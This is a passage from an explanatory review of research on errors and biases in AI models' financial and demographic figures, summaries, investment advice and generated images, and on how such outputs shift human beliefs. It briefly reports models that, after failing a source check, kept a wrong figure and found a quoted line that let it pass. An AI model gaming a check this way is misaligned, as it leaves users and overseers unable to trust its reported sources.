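Another possible cause is that the Nigerian figures are too new. A single survey report, published in 2025, supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and some models may have had little exposure to it in training. The researchers reply that the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, with 9.2% right compared with 8.6% for the recent survey. But only three questions concern that census. The low scores across the continent are stronger evidence against this explanation, because the figures for other countries come from World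 Bank and survey databases rather than one new report.

The study therefore shows that errors are unevenly distributed, but not whether they tend to be too high or too low. Some probably do. Nigeria's fertility rate has been falling, so a model that repeats an older figure will overstate it. Any outdated number will be wrong in a predictable direction if the true one has been steadily rising or falling.

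### Revenue of large and small companies

Models also treat companies within one country unequally. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022, in 197,011 questions. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the true figure and as a hallucination if it was further off. They put answers without a number in a separate category. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

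Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54% of companies in 2017 but only 6% in 1995. It also did much better on large companies. A tenfold rise in a company's market value (the total price of its shares) multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. For example, odds of 20 to 80, a 20% chance, would rise to about 41 to 59, a 41% chance. The multiplier was 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The models also did better on companies that attracted more attention from investors or wrote more readable reports, which is consistent with the coverage view.

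Invented figures were also more common for large companies. In Llama-3-70B, the same tenfold rise multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.2. Right and wrong answers can both become more common because the model gives a figure more often. The table applies the study's two multipliers to a hypothetical starting point.

| Out of 100 questions | Right figure | Wrong figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|
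| Smaller companies | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Companies ten times larger | 41 | 34 | 25 |

An investor who asked about the larger companies would see more wrong figures in total, but a smaller share of the figures they received would be wrong (45%, compared with 60% for the smaller companies). Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers reward guessing, since a model may have learned enough about a famous company to produce a plausible guess.

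The study measured the size of each error but didn't report its direction, so it shows that the errors were uneven but not whether they favored one direction. A small follow-up asked GPT-4o whether to buy or sell shares in 2,751 companies, and allowed it to answer that it didn't know enough. The odds of a "buy" answer rose by about 8% with each tenfold increase in market value. This is a small effect, based on one year of data.

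### One state's limit for another's

A wrong figure is sometimes the correct figure for another place. Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, has income limits that vary by state and are expressed as a percentage of the federal poverty level. In *Right Number, Wrong State*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Feng asked each question twice, allowing the models no web search and little or no reasoning.

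Claude gave another state's current limit both times for 10 of the 153 questions, and GPT did so for 25. For example, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% when asked about infants in New Mexico.

These counts depend heavily on how the researcher rules out coincidence. The 51 places share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number will often match another state's by chance. It may also be an old figure for the right state. Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Feng's main count excludes such cases. Counting every match with another state would give totals of 37 for Claude and 47 for GPT, while the strictest method gives 8 and 15.

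Substituting one state's limit for another's would be a clear case of bias if models mostly gave the limits of large or famous states. Feng tested whether figures that a model got right for one state tended to appear as its answers for others, and found no significant pattern. The test could use only 35 states, so it could have missed a real pattern. For now, it is safer to treat these substitutions as ordinary errors.

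The outdated figures are more likely to err in one direction. Both models gave an old limit for parents in about a quarter of the 51 places. Many states set this limit in dollars. If a state leaves the amount unchanged while the poverty level rises with prices, the limit falls as a percentage of that level, so an old percentage will be too high. Some parents would then think they qualified when they didn't. Feng doesn't report the direction of these errors, but could easily calculate it from the data.

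### Questions about personal finances

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions. One was about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that could have led the user to break the rules.

In a 2026 test, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 questions about personal finance. Its experts' marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The marks rate the quality of the answers, so they don't mean that a third or more were wrong. ChatGPT invented a savings product. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates from before the October 2024 increase, so anyone who relied on them would set aside too little.

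The tools leaned most clearly towards the US, tending to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that travel insurers check, whereas British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the American figure might fail to declare an illness and find that the policy didn't cover it.

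Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results with web search switched on. Both objections to the scores are reasonable, but they are weaker against the American lean, because Mor-Lan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger test of 32 models.

A model may also assume the wrong kind of customer. Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested AI answers to questions about Indian investment funds. In one case, an Indian living abroad wanted to know how much money a sale would bring in. The fund must withhold tax from such investors but doesn't withhold it from residents. When the customer's profile left out where they lived, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered as if they lived in India, which would overstate a payment of about 536,000 rupees by 16,500.

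The calculation is correct for most Indian investors and the error affects only those living abroad, so it is a better example of bias than an arithmetic mistake would be. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had failed in earlier trials, so the result shows how the error arises but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The newest models they tested looked up the missing fact without being told to.

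### Charts that don't match their data

A chart can be wrong even when the user supplies every number. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image models on 600 requests for infographics, with the data included in each prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether every item appeared and whether the bar sizes matched the values. Its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

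The best model, Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its graphics were entirely correct. Each graphic had about nine checks, and if a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass all nine 39% of the time. When asked for 15 bubbles showing the most visited websites, Nano Banana Pro drew 16. GPT-Image-1.5 passed 55% of the checks and got 12% of its graphics entirely right. Across all ten models, 21% of graphics passed the check for including all the data, and 26% of the checks on bar sizes and similar features succeeded. The models did much better on titles and decoration.

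Editing an existing chart is also hard for image models. *PaintBench* (2026) includes 600 tasks such as adding or removing a bar. Nano Banana 2 scored 15.9% and GPT-Image-2 15.6%. The test dates from June, so it doesn't cover the image models OpenAI has released since.

None of these results shows bias, because the researchers didn't report whether wrong bars tended to be too tall or too short, or which items were omitted, though both would be easy to measure. If image models tended to omit the smallest items, for instance, a chart of spending by region would leave out the smallest regions.

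One remedy is to have ordinary software set the size of the bars. *ArtChart* (2026) describes a system that first draws the data as a plain grey chart without text, then has an image model add the style while following those shapes. This only helps if the numbers are right. *DEEPCHART* (2026) tested models on making charts from scientific papers, financial filings and other reports, and found that they could produce a plausible chart from the wrong data. A reader is even less likely to notice this than a misdrawn bar, because the chart matches its own labels.

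### Giving models the documents

If models get Nigerian figures wrong because they never learned them, giving them the right report should help. Afolabi and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *AfriEconQA*, using questions based on 204 World Bank reports about African economies. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on 826 of these questions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and mostly measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

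| What GPT-5.5 received | Score, all questions | Score, single facts |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.364 | 0.173 |
| Five passages found by search software | 0.594 | 0.761 |
| The passage containing the answer | 0.634 | 0.825 |

Retrieval made answers about single facts, such as an inflation rate, much more accurate. Much of the remaining error came from the search. The five results included the correct report for 96% of questions, but the correct passage for only 50%. World Bank reports repeat the same indicator, so the search software often found a passage that looked right but gave the figure for a different year, country or forecast.

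Ajayi and colleagues give three examples of these near misses.

| Question | Correct figure | Figure given after retrieval | Source of the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia's inflation in 2024 | 5.6% | 5.5% | The average for the year instead of the December rate |
| Ghana's projected poverty rate in 2025 | 53.3% | 53.8% | A different target in the same report |
| Malawi's loss of economic output by 2050 from climate change | 15.8% | 15.7% | A different climate scenario |

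Most readers wouldn't mind errors this small. The benchmark accepts numbers within 1% of the correct one, so the answers for Ghana and Malawi would apparently pass. The answer for Somalia is arguably right too, because the question didn't specify December. Near misses are still worrying because the neighbouring figure could be much further from the correct one. In a country where prices had just surged, the average rate for the year and the December rate might differ by tens of percentage points.

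AfriEconQA covers only African economies, so it can't show whether retrieval closes the gap with Britain and America. Testing that would mean rerunning the NaijaFacts questions with each country's reports attached. Retrieval should narrow the gap wherever a good report exists, but it can't supply a figure that nobody has collected.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) ran a similar test on company filings, but the models didn't have to search for the pages. It gave ten small open models 1,000 questions about the latest filings of 45 large US companies, each with three pages that usually included the one with the answer. The models had to give the figure and its page number, and quote the text it came from.

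The models answered between 17% and 83% of the answerable questions correctly and with a valid quote. They are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models would probably do better. Accuracy averaged 79% for current figures in the main financial statements but 41% for figures in running text. The lower accuracy on text casts some doubt on the idea that tables are the main obstacle, although tables may still be harder for models to learn from in training than to read on a page. All 45 companies are large, so the study can't show whether models read small companies' filings less well.

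### What checks against the source add

Nandula also tested an automatic check of whether the model's quote appeared on the page and contained the figure. This catches invented numbers, but not a real number that the model took from the wrong column or reported in thousands instead of millions. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% gave a figure from the correct line but the wrong period or column.

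One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. Qwen3.5-9B, the most accurate model, quoted the correct line but picked the wrong one of its four figures, answering −2,874 million dollars instead of 3,145 million.

Asking a model to try again after a failed check increased accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. In four models it significantly increased that number, because a model could keep its wrong figure and find a line that contained it. Letting models reason at length before answering worked better, as these three examples show.

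| Model | Right answers, normal | Right answers, with reasoning | Wrong answers that passed, normal | Wrong answers that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 74.6% | 36 | 16 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 81.3% | 64 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 82.3% | 110 | 61 |

Qwen's accuracy fell partly because the model sometimes reached the length limit before finishing. Nandula suggests a stricter check that also requires the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units. This would directly address the two most common errors, but nobody has tested it on this benchmark yet.

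Even a stricter check may not be enough if the source is poorly labelled. Yadav and colleagues asked models for the net inflow into Indian share funds, meaning the new money investors had added. The only data supplied was a figure labelled "growth", which was the change in the funds' total value. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the inflow, so its answer was 2.9 times too high. The answer matched the data exactly, so a check that only compared the two would pass it.

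Three models made errors of this general kind in 96 of 126 answers when they had one vaguely labelled record, but in only 7 of 126 when they had every relevant figure with a clear label. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times with the vague record, and otherwise mostly pointed out the problem or asked the user. An AI judge caught the mislabelled figures only when the researchers told it what each field meant. Clear labels may therefore reduce errors more than another round of checking. No check of this kind can show whether a summary has left out a more important figure.

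Some sources already have labels that software can read. Large US companies tag the figures in their filings with the unit, the period and the item, and Nandula took the correct answers from those tags. A chatbot could also use the tags instead of reading the table. Afolabi and colleagues similarly collected their African statistics from World Bank and survey databases, so those figures are available in a better form than a PDF. Software would still have to choose between the databases, because the World Bank's fertility rates differ from those in the national surveys.

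## Financial summaries and investment advice

A financial summary can mislead an investor even if all its figures are correct. If a company's sales rose 8% because of one large order that won't recur, a summary that mentions the increase but not the order will make readers too optimistic. Similarly, a chatbot can have the right facts but give bad advice because it favours one side when weighing them.

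### Summaries that change the verdict

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a summary changes the investment verdict its source supports. The study used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

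A language model summarized each document in 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. A second model then read either the full document or the summary and estimated the probability of three outcomes for the company's shares over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bearish), a gain of more than 5% (bullish), or something in between (neutral). The researchers counted a decision flip when the most likely outcome differed between the summary and the full document.

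Models don't always reach the same verdict twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full documents. On rereading, the models changed 7.0% of their verdicts on filings and 5.7% of those on earnings calls. When they read a plain summary by GPT-5.4 mini instead, they changed 31.5% and 24.9%, so summarising accounted for most of the changes.

The researchers split the filings into single facts and sorted them into three groups to find out what the summaries had lost. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in profit. Context facts, such as comparisons, causes and warnings, help the reader interpret that signal. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost much less context because the calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

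In one example, Lockheed Martin's management described Golden Dome, a US missile defence project, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify, and warned on the same earnings call that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes. One model's summary of the call listed Golden Dome as a main source of new growth and omitted the warning. This summary led to a bullish verdict, whereas the full transcript led to a neutral one.

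The researchers then added the missing context back to the filing summaries that had flipped the verdict, which restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%. Lost context is therefore an important cause of the flips, but it accounts for only about 20 percentage points of the recovery, and most verdicts stayed flipped even with the context added back. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, where the missing context restored 33% of verdicts and the other facts restored 19–27%.

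Whether these flips are bias depends on their direction. The researchers compared four summarising models and found that some moved verdicts on certain companies towards bearish and others towards bullish. Any two models led to the same verdict on only about three-quarters of the documents. Such errors might partly cancel out across many tools, but an investor who always uses the same tool gets its tilt on every company and has no second summary for comparison.

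*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "narrative bias", in which a model turns scattered evidence into a neater story than the evidence supports. Its example is a summary of an earnings call that presents steady growth and leaves out the warning signs. The paper also cites research in which summaries tended to make neutral or negative text more positive.

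The main experiment used two language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, as readers, whereas a human analyst might notice a missing caveat or check the filing. It also treated the verdict from the full document as correct without testing it against the shares' later performance. A smaller trial in a commercial forecasting product did use real returns. The product ranked shares less accurately from plain summaries than from full documents, so at least some of the lost material was useful.

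### Getting summaries to keep the context

Lee and colleagues tested several ways of shortening the documents, all to about the same length.

| What the reading model received | Filings flipped | Earnings calls flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
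| A summary written under instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an AI agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Text with less informative words deleted (two versions) | 43.0–49.8% | 40.8–59.7% |

The agent in the second-to-last row looks for points where two summaries disagree, searches the source for the relevant passages, and picks the summary that overstates less. It is not allowed to edit the text because its edits in early trials tended to break the context again. In the commercial trial, this method improved the ranking of shares by 8.3% compared with using the full documents.

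This method's advantage over instructing one model to keep the context was not statistically significant, so the instruction alone may work nearly as well. With either method, about one verdict in five still flipped, roughly three times the rate from rereading. Longer summaries didn't solve the problem either, as flips in a smaller test stayed well above the rereading rate even at 40 bullets.

The instruction to keep context also tells the model that someone will use the summary to make an investment judgement, which may have a side effect. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, found that this kind of information can change how a model interprets a document. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the sentiment of earnings calls from −1 to 1, with and without an extra sentence saying that the score would help predict share returns.

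With the extra sentence stating the purpose, the scores predicted returns better, but only for months before the model's training data ended in October 2023. That sentence probably led the model to draw on patterns it had learned about what happened next, so the score no longer reflected the call alone. Cao and colleagues recommend leaving the purpose out of such requests where possible. Nobody has tested whether the context instruction would still work without the stated purpose.

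### Testing models with balanced evidence

A model that reads every relevant fact may still prefer some shares to others. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fictional arguments, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for buying and selling each of 427 well-known US shares. Every argument predicted a price change of exactly 5%. Six other models then received equal numbers of buy and sell arguments about a share and had to choose whether to buy or sell it. Since the evidence was evenly matched, any consistent choice had to come from the model.

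Each model chose whether to buy or sell each share ten times, with the arguments in random order. The preference score is the absolute difference between the number of buy and sell answers, divided by ten. Nine buys and one sell give 0.8, and so do one buy and nine sells. The score measures how consistently a model picks one side, but not which side it picks. A model that answered at random would average about 0.25, not zero.

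The table shows the average scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value.

| Model | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most models prefer large companies, and attribute this to the greater amount of text about them. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring size groups was statistically significant in four of the six models. But these scores show only that the models were more consistent about large companies. A model that rejected Apple every time would get the same score as one that always bought it. The greater amount of text could plausibly explain consistency in either direction, since a model trained on more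 text about a company may well give more consistent answers about it.

Even the "small" companies in this test belonged to the S&P 500 for five years running, so the results don't cover really small firms or ones that failed. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% mentioned the bias from leaving out companies that went bankrupt or left the market.

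In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave six models arguments for buying shares that had recently risen and opposing arguments for betting on a reversal. All six chose the reversal more often, and the preference was significant in four.

The models also often kept their preference when most of the evidence opposed it. They nearly always switched when all the evidence was against their preference, but much less often when some of it was supportive. Even when the price change predicted in the opposing arguments was 15%, compared with 5% in the supporting ones, most models switched less than 60% of the time. The researchers warn that this test may not work on newer reasoning models, which might just compare the two numbers.

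### Adjusting the lean inside a model

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, repeated the balanced test with a signed score, which runs from −1 for a model that always sells to 1 for one that always buys.

| Model | Score | Approximate share of buy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.10 | 55% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 | 50% |
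| Mistral Small 24B | −0.03 | 49% |

Two of the five models leaned strongly towards buying and two were close to neutral, so training on financial text doesn't inevitably make a model optimistic. Specialised training doesn't necessarily remove such leanings either. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues tested 23 models and found stronger financial biases in those built for finance.

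The researchers then corrected the lean without changing the prompt or retraining the model. A model calculates many thousands of internal values for each token, and they searched for a single one (a "neuron") that reliably shifted the balance between buying and selling. In Qwen3-8B, adding the right fixed amount to that value brought the score from 0.58 to −0.01 and changed about 30% of the decisions. Scores on seven general and financial tests changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

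The adjustment also changed how Qwen3-8B did research. When the model had to search earnings calls before deciding, the neutral setting increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in its search queries and by 74% in its final memos. The model's bias had evidently affected which evidence it looked for as well as how it judged it. A written instruction to be pessimistic became less effective as the researchers added more unrelated text to the prompt, but the adjustment kept working.

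The method requires access to a model's internal values, so customers of a closed product such as ChatGPT can't use it. The research task also needed a setting about three times as strong as the simple buy-or-sell test did, so a company would have to recalibrate the method for each use. Adjusting the setting shifts the overall balance but doesn't change preferences for particular companies or industries.

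A neutral score doesn't mean good advice. At the neutral setting, Qwen3-8B switched from buying to selling both JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia on the same evenly matched evidence, and neither answer was more correct. Park and colleagues accept this and argue that how bullish a model should be depends on the investor's aims. A firm that earns money when customers buy could use the same control to make its adviser more bullish.

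### When several models agree

An investor might try to avoid one model's bias by asking several. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, tested this with daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. "Sell" made up 1.8% of Claude's calls, 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's.

All three gave a recommendation on the same share and date 189 times. In calm markets, they all recommended buying in 97.0% of these cases. After a fall in the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, they still did so in 95.6%.

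A majority vote among models improves accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 60.1% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.9% of the time. Here their errors were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones by the standard formula, 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96). Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one model alone.

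The unanimous buy recommendations almost guarantee the high correlation, because when all three models recommend buying, they are all right if the share rises and all wrong if it falls. The models still had some value, since in calm markets their unanimous buys were right 61.9% of the time, while shares in the sample rose 53.2% of the time.

One person kept this record, which covers a few shares over nine months. It probably overstates how often the models agree because it counts only buy and sell calls, leaving out every occasion when one of the three said "hold". Still, agreement among chatbots is weak evidence that a share is worth buying if they would all have said so anyway. The optimism became costly in the autumn, when the index fell by nearly 20% between 7 October and 20 November. DeepSeek's proportion of buy calls dropped in those months, while Claude's stayed high.

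### Optimism about foreign companies

Models from different countries agree less about Chinese companies. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared forecasts by the American ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 of year-end 2024 share prices and earnings for nearly 5,000 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training data ended around the middle of that year.

ChatGPT's share price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a difference of about 12.5% of the average share price. Its forecasts of earnings per share were 0.4 yuan higher, or 68% of average earnings. It also described the companies more positively. ChatGPT's forecasts were less accurate, with errors 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

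The researchers call this "foreign bias", in contrast to human investors' usual preference for companies from their own country. They trace it to missing news. ChatGPT was most optimistic about firms whose bad news had appeared in Chinese media but not in American media. When American media had missed good news, ChatGPT was more pessimistic than DeepSeek. Missing news can therefore make forecasts more optimistic or more pessimistic, and a user who doesn't know what is missing can't tell which.

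Several tests support this explanation. When both models received summaries of two years of Chinese news about each firm, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. It was also smaller for Chinese firms listed in the US, which get more coverage in English, and insignificant for American firms. The two models made similar forecasts for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so a Chinese name alone didn't cause the optimism.

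Adding the missing material removed the skew, which is some of the best evidence for the coverage view. The remedy is also easy to apply, at least where local news exists and the user knows to supply it.

Bohui Zhang (2026), in a discussion also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found the evidence convincing but questioned how far it extends, because the study used one American model, one Chinese model and one forecast date. He calculated that even DeepSeek's price forecasts missed by more than 40% of the average share price, so an investor might do better to ignore both models. He also suggested testing companies under US sanctions, which ChatGPT might have more information about. The invented companies puzzled him, because a model that can produce a forecast for a nonexistent firm may not be relying on information about real firms as much as the explanation assumes.

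### Copying the analyst's rating

Giving a model more documents can introduce a different bias, because documents contain opinions. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports by professional share analysts, each opening with a rating. The analysts were bullish in 72% of the reports and bearish in 0.3%.

The researchers gave 19 models three versions of each report, one with the real rating, one with no rating and one with a false rating, and asked each model for its own rating. The table shows five of the models.

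| Model | Matched the analyst, rating removed | Matched the analyst, rating shown | Matched a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 49% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 88% | 98% | 11% |

The false ratings give the clearest evidence of copying. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only about 13% of reports when it saw no rating, so it could have matched a false rating by chance at most that often, but it matched 34% of them. Gemma 7B matched 11%, which chance could explain, although it too moved closer to the analysts when it saw their real ratings.

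Copying the analysts' ratings matters because the analysts were poor forecasters. The researchers compared the ratings with later returns, which they classed as bullish (30%), bearish (30%) or neutral (40%). The analysts were right 33% of the time, as were most of the models when they could see the rating, while answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%.

As a remedy, Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence containing a strongly opinionated word. This raised GPT-4's accuracy to 36% and that of the best model, Yi-1.5-9B, to 38%. Many of the open models gained 2–4 points or more compared with removing the rating alone, but none reached 40%. Deleting whole sentences could also leave out warnings that a reader needs, as the plain summaries did. The researchers also trained some open models to prefer reasoning that ignored the analyst, and report that this reduced copying and improved accuracy.

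### Details about the customer

Some details about a customer, such as the country where they live and pay tax, should change the financial advice a chatbot gives. The customer's race shouldn't affect which fund it recommends, and neither should irrelevant details in the conversation. Zheng, in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found that details with no bearing on the payoff made AI financial advice unstable, so a customer's identity could affect it too.

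In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how identity affects a related task, judging whether financial claims are true. They collected 144 claims of worldwide interest from the fact-checking site Snopes and gave them to 22 models in English, Chinese, Greek and Bengali. Each model judged the claims once on their own and again with a description of a person, such as an investor in a certain region or a company owner of a certain ethnicity and faith.

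The models were generally good at spotting false claims, whatever the description. They did worse on true claims, where descriptions set in mainland China or the wider Asia-Pacific region generally lowered their scores and American ones mostly raised them. A user in Shanghai who mentions where they live might therefore be more likely to be told that a true report is false.

Ethnicity and faith also affected the scores, but the effect depended on the person's role. Descriptions of Americans raised the scores for both ordinary investors and company owners, while descriptions of Chinese investors lowered them. For Arab Muslims, Latino Christians and African Christians and Muslims, the scores fell when the person was an ordinary investor and rose when they owned a company. A company that tested its chatbot with only one kind of customer could miss these effects or get their direction wrong.

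Only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so a different answer on one of them changes the share of true claims that a model correctly identifies by about four percentage points. Averaging over 22 models makes the pattern steadier than any single model's result, but all the models were tested on the same 23 true claims.

Judging a claim is also different from giving advice. A test of advice on pay, loans or investing would keep the customer's income, savings, debts and goals the same, change only the stated sex, race or origin, and compare the salary, interest rate or portfolio the model suggests. The sex gap in the CVs that ChatGPT wrote and scored is a reason to include pay, because a model that describes women as less experienced might also advise them to ask for lower salaries.

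### What regulators ask of firms

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to these tools. In June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses a chatbot to summarise research or write to customers therefore has to supervise it. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 says its members most commonly use generative AI to summarise and extract information, and lists hallucination and bias among the risks.

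In the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms in May 2024 that they must still act in their clients' best interests when they use AI. The AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but the rules for such software have been delayed until December 2027. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex or national origin, whatever software they use.

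FINRA also requires firms' communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and this requirement comes closest to addressing the problem of lost context. A firm could send customers an unbalanced summary of the Lockheed Martin call even after checking every number in it and finding no mistakes.

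## Effects on what people believe and decide

An unbalanced summary of an earnings call costs a customer money only if the customer believes it and acts on it. Similarly, a skewed set of pictures of doctors may not change what people think about doctors. Psychologists have tested for such effects, mostly with pictures of people and mostly in a single session.

### Choosing a financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the US, only 44% of financial managers are men of any ethnicity.

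One hundred online participants looked at six photographs of real people and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times with different photographs. Next, 50 of them saw 100 screens, each showing three AI-generated images of financial managers for 1.5 seconds, roughly how long people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. The other 50 saw fractals, which are abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the first task.

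| Person chosen | Before managers | After managers | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

White men gained 5.8 percentage points among people who saw the managers and lost 1.1 among those who saw fractals. The difference of about 7 points is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

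Choices can also change without any relevant pictures, as the fractal group picked Black women 2.5 points more often the second time, for no obvious reason. Fractals are also a weak comparison, which is a bigger problem, because some participants may have taken 300 pictures of managers as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. A third group that saw a more balanced set of generated managers would have shown how much of the change came from the skew in the pictures.

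In a preregistered survey experiment, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, 2024) found that inclusive sets of AI-generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, while non-inclusive sets increased them. They found no evidence that labelling the faces as AI-generated made a difference. If that holds more widely, the EU's labelling rule will do little to reduce the effect of such faces on bias.

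### Three days later

The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from ordinary web images. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google. Participants in one group each searched for pictures of 22 occupations, those in another each searched Google News for text about 22 occupations, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. All of them then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

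The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. This difference is small, but it was much larger for some jobs. People who had searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, compared with −0.62 among those who had searched for pictures.

Participants also took an implicit association test straight after the searches and again three days later. The test measures whether people are quicker to pair men with science and women with the arts than the reverse. On the second test, only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group.

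Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* reports that after three days these people had stronger biases than they had held before. The researchers couldn't have known that, because nobody took the implicit-bias test before the searches. They call the results of that test "suggestive", partly because psychologists dispute how reliable it is. The image and text groups' scores also didn't differ significantly immediately after the searches. The three-day result is therefore a reason to doubt that the effect disappears at once, but weak evidence of lasting change.

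In their later work on age, Guilbeault and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 459 people and found that googling pictures of occupations strengthened participants' age-related gender bias.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) tested written advice in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at strangers' faces and chose the character traits that fitted their first impressions, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the traits in the advice beforehand, and in two experiments they had GPT-3.5 turn them into short descriptions.

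Advice that matched gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted stereotypes reversed the pattern, and participants gave women more of the typically male traits. Neutral descriptions removed the bias in one experiment but not in the other, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits.

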